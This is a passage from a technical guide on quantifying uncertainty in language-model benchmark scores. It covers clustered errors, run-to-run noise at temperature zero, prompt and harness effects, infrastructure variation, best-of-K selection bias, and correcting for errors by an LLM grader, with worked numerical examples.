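u²(clustered) = u² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − S)(sⱼ − S)

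Here sᵢ is the score on item i, S is the overall score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. For equal groups of m items, with correlation ρ between items in the same group, this is close to u² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the example's 400 items were four questions on each of 100 passages, with a correlation of one third, the variance would double and u would rise from 0.020 to 0.028. With perfect correlation, u would be 0.040, the same as for 100 independent items.

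Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, which have several questions per passage, and on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
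| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The correction for related items is large for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and small for RACE-H, which has three or four. Related items matter only for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the passages are fixed, so the formula that assumes independence could be wrong only if items share run noise.

Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make the run-to-run row zero, though evaluators sometimes assume it does. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one, but in practice results still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports tests of three open-weight models with two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with ten runs per configuration. Scores from single runs differed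 by 2.2 to 6.0 points within a configuration. The standard deviation never fell at temperature zero, and in one case it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, though ten runs are too few to show that the rise is real.

They also traced how this happens. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the same model wrote identical text for 93 tokens (word fragments). At the 94th, it planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source files in the other. In one run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

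Setting the temperature to zero can also change the measurand. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature zero with the same harness. In JCGM's vocabulary of metrology, a Type A evaluation uses values obtained under "defined measurement conditions", and temperature is one of those conditions.

Even making the model fully deterministic would not make the score a more certain estimate of generalized accuracy. Miller gives the example of a true/false test in which pᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, σ_B² is 1/12 and σ_W² is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always passes or always fails each item, so σ_W² falls to 0 but σ_B² rises to 1/4. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature zero repeated runs cannot reduce any of it. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the aim is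 to study the model at the new setting.

Response caching also makes scores look more certain than they are. To save money, some evaluation software stores the answer to each request and returns it when the request is repeated. Five "runs" are then one run copied five times. Every item scores 0 or 5, so the estimate of σ_W² and the calculated uncertainty of the benchmark accuracy are both zero. In the example, the uncertainty of the benchmark accuracy should be 0.0125, because there was only one run. The uncertainty of the generalized accuracy is still correct, at 0.0229 for a single run. The evaluator can detect caching by comparing answers, because long answers that match word for word at a normal temperature almost certainly come from a cache.

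### How the practice developed

These formulas are not new, but evaluators were slow to use them. When Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote in 2024, most reports on language models gave scores without error bars. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, but Miller argued that its intervals were probably too narrow on reading-comprehension tests because they ignored that several questions can share a passage. Miller's main step was to treat the questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen population, which leads to the split between σ_B² and σ_W². Miller's rule for choosing the number of runs is to stop once σ_W²/r is much smaller than σ_B², which happens by about five runs in the example (0.0125 against 0.1475).

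One group of researchers reran tests of reasoning about compass directions to see how the number of repeats affected the mean score and the prediction interval, the range where the next run's score should fall. They noted that few benchmark studies tried to quantify uncertainty, partly because repeats take time and money, and they proposed a cheap way to do so.

Bjarnason and colleagues found in 2026 that most researchers still run an agent only once per task. But according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work in a command line, now requires at least five public trials per task. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that applies clustered errors to the output of common evaluation harnesses, and describes every routine in it as decades old. Miller's threefold increase in standard error comes from different questions about the same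 passage, not from repeated sampling of the same item as *evalci* states, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs matter.

### NIST's comparison of methods

The most thorough treatment so far is NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report by Keller and colleagues. They tested 22 leading language models through the developers' interfaces on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They also checked the methods on simulated data, where the right answer is known.

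They compared three ways of calculating an interval. The simple-average method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n and ignores repeated trials. The "regression-free" method also averages the results, but it uses the repeated trials and a different formula for each kind of accuracy, as in the calculation above. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) fits an equation for the probability of success on each question.

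NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond gave similar accuracy estimates with every method, but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method, and wider than the data justified. For generalized accuracy, the simple average was valid but gave the widest intervals, the regression-free method gave narrower ones and the GLMM gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model beats another can depend on which accuracy the evaluator means. In the example, the simple average likewise gives the larger uncertainty, 0.0229 for either accuracy, while the regression-free method gives 0.020 for generalized accuracy and 0.0056 for benchmark accuracy.

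In its simplest form, a GLMM for a benchmark is:

log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = a + bᵢ

Here a is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy item i is, which the GLMM treats as a random draw from a normal distribution. Analysts call bᵢ a random effect. A fixed effect, by contrast, is a separate constant for each item, with no claim about other items. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used both to compare language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers, with papers as random effects and questions as fixed ones. Its conclusions therefore extend to other papers but not to other questions. (A Bayesian version would add prior distributions for the parameters.)

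The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The regression-free interval for generalized accuracy requires enough independently drawn items. The simple GLMM also assumes that attempts at an item are independent once its difficulty is known, and that item difficulties are normally distributed on the log scale. The normality assumption could fail if, say, a tenth of the items had wrong answer keys, because every model would fail those items regardless of ability. Keller and colleagues claim the gain in precision only for well-specified models. NIST notes that a GLMM offers some ways to check its assumptions, and that these checks can also expose faults in the benchmark. For a single model on a few hundred items, the regression-free figure is the safer entry in an uncertainty budget.

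The GLMM also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to the models' results. NIST suggests that models and people may find different questions hard, or that the ratings are unreliable. Either way, describing a benchmark's population as "expert-level questions" gives little information about how a model would do on another question from that population.

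The models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the table task, their scores varied less between runs of the same question and more from one question to another. For yes/no marks with the same average, the between-question variance σ_B² and the within-question variance σ_W² must add up to the same total (0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14), so a task with more of one has less of the other. Extra runs would therefore narrow the generalized interval more for Formal Fallacies, and new questions would narrow it more for Penguins in a Table.

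## Prompt wording, harness and serving infrastructure

All 2,000 marks in the example come from one prompt, one harness and one set of servers, so their scatter contains no information about δ_P or δ_H, the corrections for prompt and harness. The evaluator has to try other prompts to learn how much the prompt affects the score. Unlike random variation between runs, the prompt is the evaluator's choice, so the spread in scores across prompts does not automatically count as uncertainty.

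### When a choice counts as uncertainty

Whether prompt wording needs a row in the uncertainty budget depends on the claim. If the claim is about the score with one named prompt, the prompt is a stated condition and needs no row. For a claim about the average over reasonable wordings, the evaluator can write several, treat them as a sample, and calculate a standard uncertainty from the spread of their scores.

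Sometimes neither treatment works. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent with a limit of 50,000 tokens per item and again with 500,000. Averaging the two scores would not help a reader who plans to use the larger limit, and the two limits don't come from any known population. The evaluator should report both scores, each with its own uncertainty. This is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when one choice changes, without including that difference in the uncertainty margin.

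A useful test is whether averaging over more alternatives would bring the result closer to what the reader wants to know. It usually would for equivalent wordings and usually wouldn't for token limits. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly distinguishes variance that shrinks with more data from sensitivity to the researcher's design choices.

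NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, acknowledges that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format or task environmental conditions", according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment recommends varying these factors systematically and reporting how performance changes.

### Measuring the effect of wording

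The evaluator first writes several equivalent wordings of the prompt. Everything that defines the task stays fixed: the question, the information supplied, and whether the model may reason before answering. The wordings can differ in anything a fluent reader would consider immaterial, such as synonyms, punctuation or the order of the instructions. Someone who did not write the wordings should check that they are equivalent, and the evaluator should finalize the list before seeing any scores.

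Adding a hint to a prompt changes the measurand, and grouping prompts with and without hints into one family of equivalent wordings would treat that change as noise. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested coding agents on four scientific tasks in which the agent had to find and operate a published specialist model. Some agents got only the task description, while others also got the name of the right model, instructions for loading it, or a full recipe. This information affected the results more than either the time limit or the size of the agent's underlying model did.

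Next, the evaluator runs every wording on the same items, so an easy or hard draw of items shifts all the scores together and does not add to their spread. In the example, the evaluator tries six wordings, including the original, and runs each one five times on the 400 items.

| Wording | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.700 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.702 |

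The six scores happen to average 0.700, with a standard deviation of 0.0187. Part of that spread is run noise, because each score would have moved a little even if the wording had stayed the same. The run noise in a score based on 2,000 marks is 0.0056, so the evaluator subtracts its variance:

s_P² = 0.0187² − 0.0056² = 0.00032, so s_P = 0.018

If the subtraction gives a negative number, run noise is enough to explain the differences between wordings, and the evaluator can report that the test found no effect of wording. With only one run per wording, the run noise would be 0.0125, and a real effect would be harder to detect.

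A score from one wording has a standard uncertainty of 0.018 from the choice of prompt. The mean score over all six wordings has a standard uncertainty of 0.018/√6, or about 0.007. The prompt line of the budget is whichever of these values matches the score the evaluator reports.

| Reported score | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one wording | Type A, spread of six wordings less run noise, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
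| Mean of six wordings | The same, divided by √6 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.007 |

Six wordings give only a rough estimate of the spread. The formula behind JCGM's figures for five and ten observations gives a relative uncertainty of about 32 percent for a standard deviation estimated from six. If the effects of wording are roughly normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.011 to 0.044.

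The estimate also depends on which prompts are in the family. Scores will probably vary less across six light paraphrases by one author than across six prompts by six people, and Messing describes the prompt effects in that study as lower bounds. Some wordings also suit some items better than others, and with 400 items this contributes to the 0.018. A larger benchmark would reduce that contribution, but not the effect of a wording that does better on every item.

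An evaluator can vary the prompt without making more calls. With 2,000 calls, they could run five wordings once each on the 400 items instead of one wording five times. The run noise in the average stays at 0.0056, and the prompt uncertainty falls from 0.018 to 0.008. Messing found the same advantage on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test. Once the evaluator had used every item in a pool of 200, putting the remaining budget into new prompts kept reducing the error of the estimate, while repeating a single prompt did not.

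### Reporting the best of several

An evaluator who has six scores may be tempted to publish the highest, here 0.726. If the measurand is the average over wordings, this score is biased. For K configurations whose effects are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected bias is:

bias = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

The Z's are independent standard normal variables, and the expected value of the largest depends only on K. For K = 6 it is 1.27, so the bias in the example is 1.27 × 0.018, or 0.023. This bias is larger than the standard uncertainty from item selection, and it always raises the score.

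| Configurations tried (K) | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Bias in the example (σ = 0.018) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.028 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.036 |

If the measurand is performance with the best available prompt, the bias is much smaller. The evaluator picks the prompt with the highest observed score, which is too high only to the extent that its runs were lucky. The observed scores have a spread of 0.0187, including run noise, so the expected bias in the example is 1.27 × 0.0056²/0.0187, or about 0.002. The rest of the winning prompt's lead is a real advantage on these 400 items, but it may not carry over to others. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another avoids both problems.

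The same formula applies to the choice of grader, harness or model version. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations of a pipeline that rates text on a 1-to-5 scale, and found an expected gain of 0.26 points even though quality did not improve. Most of that gain came from the choice of judge (a language model used as the grader). Averaging over eight prompts with a single judge reduced the gain by only 12 percent, while averaging over three judges with a single prompt reduced it by 30 percent.

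Messing cites a real case from Singh and colleagues (2025), in which Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the best. Some of the winner's lead could have been real, because the variants were different models. Messing estimates that 27 tries inflate the best score roughly 40 percent more than ten do, but the formula gives about 30 percent.

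### How much prompts matter in practice

Messing reports that Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that formatting choices alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points. That figure is the range from the worst format to the best, measured on models that are now several generations old. Ranges also grow with the number of formats tried. With six formats and normally distributed effects, the range averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so a published range should not go into a budget as a standard uncertainty.

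Newer results on prompt wording vary widely. Messing reports that Romanou and colleagues (2026) found that meaning-preserving changes to the input accounted for up to half of the variance in performance. In Messing's own MMLU experiment, prompt wording accounted for 0.5 percent of the variance and items for 43.4 percent. The Princeton researchers ran over 500 evaluations of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts but could fail when someone rephrased the request. They call these findings preliminary because the evaluations covered few benchmarks.

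Even a 0.5 percent share of the variance of a single mark is not negligible, because the components shrink at different rates as the test grows. In the example, item differences make up about 70 percent of this variance and wording about 0.15 percent. But the score averages over 400 items and only one wording, so the item variance is divided by 400 and the wording variance is not reduced. The resulting standard uncertainties are almost the same, 0.019 for items and 0.018 for wording.

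This also explains why ignoring the prompt makes intervals less reliable on larger benchmarks. Suppose the evaluator reports 0.70 ± 0.04, based on items and runs only, with a coverage factor of 2. If the prompt adds a standard uncertainty of 0.018, the interval contains the true value about 86 percent of the time instead of 95. With 4,000 items, the interval would shrink to ± 0.013 but the prompt uncertainty would stay the same, so the interval would contain the true value only about half the time. Messing's simulations show the same decline in coverage. On the MMLU data, the ordinary standard error was 57 percent smaller than one that also covered the choice of prompt and model tested, so prompts account for only part of that gap.

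### One model, two harnesses

The harness can affect a score far more than the prompt wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules a player has to work out, and models are scored by comparing their actions with a human baseline. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

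| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures were the best score on each harness, 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter, and they come from different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort on both and 80.5 points at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affects scores on the Standard harness but barely affects them on the Provider Adapter, where they are close to 100 percent. The example's measurement model assumes that the corrections for prompt, harness and other factors add up, so an equation of that kind could not describe these results.

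Two months earlier, OpenAI had examined why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both features but published no score for either change alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

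OpenAI argues that evaluators should run models with the same settings as its products, because those match real use. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to buy the product. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. That is a reasonable basis for comparing providers, but the same interface may affect some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more when the harness deletes it.

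ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which treats the harness as a condition and the pair of results as a sensitivity analysis. Readers can still be misled if the labels are lost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness.

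### Harness effects on agent leaderboards

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but other benchmarks for agents also show large differences between harnesses (often called *scaffolds* in these studies). *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Among models that appear with at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness is 15.6 points. Among harnesses that appear with several models, the median gap between the best and worst model is 12.0 points.

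Five combinations of model and harness appear more than once on the leaderboard, and scores for the same combination differ by a median of 5.4 points. In the largest case, three submissions that used the same named harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The developers had presumably changed the harness between submissions, so an evaluator who states the harness as a condition needs to include its version. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, because teams choose which combinations to submit and put different amounts of effort into them.

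*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a very small controlled test. Three models attempted the same 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, once with each of four harnesses. A single model's scores with its best and worst harnesses differed by as much as 0.267 (four of the 15 tasks). Run noise could explain much of that difference. However, the same harness was the worst for all three models, which would happen about one time in 16 if the order were random.

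*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in success between its sources, using 29,923 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The results cover nine benchmarks, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The table groups the paper's figures, which are averages over refits that each left out one combination of benchmark and harness.

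| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tasks within a benchmark | 32.8% |
| Differences between benchmarks | 25.8% |
| Residual, including run noise | 23.7% |
| Harness, alone and in combination with tasks, benchmarks or models | 12.0% |
| Model, alone and in combination with tasks or benchmarks | 5.6% |

The harness alone accounts for only 2.0 percent, while its combination with the task accounts for 5.2 percent. So changing the harness often changes which tasks an agent solves without making the agent better or worse overall.

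The analysis cannot show how much of the variance is run-to-run noise, because the leaderboard rarely repeats the same model, harness and task. The residual therefore combines that noise with any effect specific to one such combination. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration repeatedly and attribute about 54 percent of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same configuration. That figure is not comparable with Hardy and colleagues' percentage, because Hardy and colleagues' total variance includes the differences between 1,117 tasks, and Wiedmann and colleagues used four.

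Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models themselves, averaged over harnesses, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. More tasks would help little, because the reliability of a model ranking has a ceiling:

reliability with unlimited tasks = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a)

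Here σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and n_a is the number of harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain on any of the nine benchmarks was about 0.10.

The choice of harness also affects rankings less than scores. A harness that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the order unchanged, but makes each score underestimate performance with an average harness by ten points. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. An uncertainty budget describes a score, so it has to include the harness effects that cancel out in a ranking.

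### Why two harnesses don't give a standard deviation

A standard deviation from only two harnesses is almost useless for the harness row, although it can be computed in the same way as for the prompt row. For normal data, a standard deviation from two observations has a relative uncertainty of 76 percent, and a 95 percent interval for the true value runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

Astra's two scores at maximum effort, 62.7 and 98.6 percent, average 80.7 percent. The standard uncertainty of that average is half their difference, or 18 points. With one degree of freedom, the coverage factor for a 95 percent interval is 12.7, which gives 80.7 ± 228 points, although scores can only range from 0 to 100.

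Even with more harnesses, an estimate of the variation between them may be imprecise. Hardy and colleagues had 13, yet their 95 percent interval for the standard deviation between harnesses runs from 0.06 to 1.74 on the log-odds scale. For a system that succeeds 70 percent of the time, a shift of 0.06 changes the success rate by about one percentage point, and a shift of 1.74 changes it by more than 20. One reason the interval is so wide is that most of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark each, and each benchmark has only two or three harnesses.

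A bigger problem is that two harnesses are rarely a sample from a larger population. Evaluators can easily write many equivalent prompts, but they usually have one harness that they built and another that the developer supplied for a reason. ARC Prize's two harnesses measure different things, so there is no need to average their scores.

An evaluator who uses two harnesses should report each score separately, with the harness's name, version and settings, and give the difference between the two scores on the same items. The budget for each score then covers items, runs, prompt and grader, with the harness as a fixed condition. If the claim covers harnesses nobody has tried, the evaluator needs a reasoned bound on the harness's effect, which is a Type B evaluation. In the example, the measurand averages over reasonable harnesses but the evaluator used only one, so the harness row stays empty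 until the evaluator sets such a bound or narrows the claim.

### Time, memory and servers

An agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which specifies recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings, from strictly enforcing those figures to setting no limit.

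Under strict enforcement, the system stopped any program that exceeded its resource allowance even for a moment, and 5.8 percent of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1 percent, but the success rate barely changed, mostly because the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources began to help the agents solve tasks. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. In total, the success rate rose by 6 points from strict limits to none.

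For example, one task in the benchmark requires fitting a statistical model, and some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. With tight memory limits, the installation fails before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds, so scores obtained with generous and tight limits measure slightly different things.

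Up to three times the recommended resources, the scores differed by just under 2 points, within the noise of the experiment. An evaluator who does not know which setting in that range produced a published score could treat the possible values as equally likely and enter a standard uncertainty of 1/√3, or about 0.6 points, in the budget. Above three times, the definition of the measurand should include the resource limit. Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted this reasoning for version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the scores.

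The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each. The company suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. That threshold is a rule of thumb, because it comes mainly from one benchmark and one company's models.

The effect of a time limit can depend on other evaluation choices. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. The spread in scores measured across time limits with one model may therefore not apply to another.

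The servers that run the AI model add variation even at temperature zero. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025) for resulting shifts of up to nine points. The run-to-run row already includes this variation, so a separate row would count it twice.

However, the row leaves out any effect common to all the runs. If the evaluator runs everything on one afternoon, a busy server may slow every run. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because slower responses use up the time limit, but has not measured the effect. It recommends running evaluations on several days and at several times of day.

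In the example, the evaluator could do one of the five runs on each of five days, with no extra runs. Run noise alone would give a standard deviation of 0.0125 between the five daily scores. If the evaluator observes 0.020, the excess, √(0.020² − 0.0125²) = 0.016, estimates the day-to-day effect and contributes 0.016/√5, or 0.007, to the uncertainty of the five-day average. If all five runs had taken place on one day, the day-to-day effect would have contributed the full 0.016, and the evaluator could not have detected it from the data.

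## Grader error and its correction

A grader that passes some wrong answers has a systematic effect on the score, which clauses 3.2.3 and 3.2.4 of the GUM cover. As with the voltmeter, JCGM asks the measurer to correct the result and to include the uncertainty of the correction, not its size, in the uncertainty budget. A small correction can therefore have a large uncertainty, as in the example.

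### Correcting a yes/no grader

A grader that marks answers as correct or incorrect can make two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of correct answers it passes, and its true-negative rate (TNR) is the proportion of incorrect answers it fails. If Y is the true proportion of correct answers, the expected raw score S combines the correct answers that pass with the incorrect ones that pass:

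S = Y × TPR + (1 − Y) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for Y gives the corrected score:

Y = (S + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

In the example, people mark 200 of the 2,000 answers, chosen at random and each from a different item, and find 140 correct and 60 incorrect. The grader had passed 133 of the 140 correct answers and failed 54 of the 60 incorrect ones, so its rates are 0.95 and 0.90. The corrected score is (0.700 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.600/0.85, or 0.706.

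The score changes by only 0.006 because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. At these rates, the grader wrongly passed about 59 of the 2,000 answers and wrongly failed about 71. Lee and colleagues show that the mistakes cancel completely when the true accuracy is (1 − TNR)/(2 − TPR − TNR), which is 0.667 here. The raw score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it. With this grader, a model with a true accuracy of 0.30 would score about 0.36, and one with 0.95 would score about 0.91, so grader error also shrinks the measured gaps between models.

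A grader that errs mostly one way needs a larger correction than one whose errors partly cancel. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, with the right verdicts known in advance. The model accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. A raw score of 0.700 from a grader with those error rates would become 0.666 after correction.

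### The two grader lines of the budget

The sensitivity coefficients are the partial derivatives of Y. Writing J for TPR + TNR − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index, they are:

∂Y/∂S = 1/J

∂Y/∂TPR = −(S + TNR − 1)/J² = −Y/J

∂Y/∂TNR = 1/J − (S + TNR − 1)/J² = (1 − Y)/J

The true-positive rate has the larger coefficient here because it applies to the correct answers, which are 71 percent of the total. Each rate is a proportion from hand-marked answers, so its standard uncertainty is √[rate × (1 − rate)/number checked].

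| Source | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's true-positive rate | Type A, 140 correct answers checked by people | 0.0184 | −0.83 | 0.0153 |
| Grader's true-negative rate | Type A, 60 incorrect answers checked by people | 0.0387 | 0.35 | 0.0134 |
| Both together | | | | 0.020 |

The grader entries in the budget together contribute as much uncertainty as item selection and run-to-run sampling combined. An evaluator who skipped the correction because it barely changed the score would leave out all of the grader's uncertainty.

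The division also affects the other lines. The evaluator estimated the effects of items, runs, prompt and harness from raw marks, so those corrections belong inside the numerator:

Y = (S + δ_R + δ_I + δ_P + δ_H + TNR − 1) / J

The sensitivity coefficients for item selection and run-to-run sampling are 1/0.85, or 1.18, instead of the 1 used in the simple sum. This raises the uncertainty contribution of item selection from 0.0192 to 0.0226 and that of run-to-run sampling from 0.0056 to 0.0066.

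Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval with the same three terms. Their term for the raw score, S(1 − S)/n, treats every answer as independent, so an evaluator with five runs per item should instead use the squared uncertainty from the item and run lines of the budget. They also add one success and one failure to each hand-marked count, which gives a grader that got all 20 checked answers right an uncertainty of 0.044 instead of zero. In simulations with 1,000 answers and 200 human labels, their 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

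They also suggest how to divide the labels between correct and incorrect answers. In the example, their rule assigns about 125 labels to correct answers and 75 to incorrect ones, but that would reduce the combined grader uncertainty only from 0.0203 to 0.0201.

The independence of the hand-marked answers matters more. In Zhu's test, five of 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors. Treating the verdicts as independent would put the rate of wrongly accepted points between about 8 and 12.5 percent, but Zhu's interval, which allows for clustering by question, runs from 5.5 to 15.5 percent.

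Statistics that need no human labels can't replace the hand check. Zhu computed a common one, the KR-20 coefficient of internal consistency, and got nearly the same value from the model's verdicts (0.522) as from the error-free ones (0.523). The coefficient depended mostly on how varied the answers were.

The rates also apply only to the grader, prompt and settings used to measure them. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had the open model Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers using 48 wordings of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 0.354 to 0.006, but increased the variation due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054. A grader at temperature 0 repeats its verdicts, including mistakes that another wording might have avoided. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the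 Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose testing a grader with small changes such as typos and synonyms before comparing it with people.

### When the grader is weak

The correction divides by J, so it becomes unreliable when the two rates add up to little more than 1 and J is close to 0. The table assumes a true accuracy of 0.706 and the same 200 hand-marked answers.

| TPR | TNR | J | Expected raw score | Uncertainty from the two rates |
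|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.638 | 0.053 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.556 | 0.232 |

With the weakest grader, an interval at k = 2 would run from about 0.24 to 1.17, beyond the maximum score of 1. At J = 0 the grader passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy. The formula can also give corrected scores above 1, which happens here whenever the raw score is above 0.95, and those scores need a different way of propagating uncertainty.

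### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human marks and uses the automatic grades to adjust them. In the notation of Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, slightly simplified, the estimate is:

Y = h + λ(S − s)

Here h is the proportion of the hand-marked sample that people marked correct, s is the proportion of the same sample that the grader passed, S is the raw score on all the answers, and λ is a weight. In the original method λ is 1. The refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the variance, which gives approximately:

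λ = Y(1 − Y)J / [S(1 − S)]

In the example, h is 0.700, s is 139/200 or 0.695, and λ is about 0.84. The grader passed a slightly smaller share of answers in the hand-marked sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was a little harder than the rest. The method therefore raises the human figure to 0.700 + 0.84 × 0.005 = 0.704.

The next table compares the standard uncertainties of three ways to use the 200 human marks.

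| Method | Unlimited automatic grades on new items | The example's 400 items, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Correction by the two rates | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| PPI++ | 0.017 | 0.024 |

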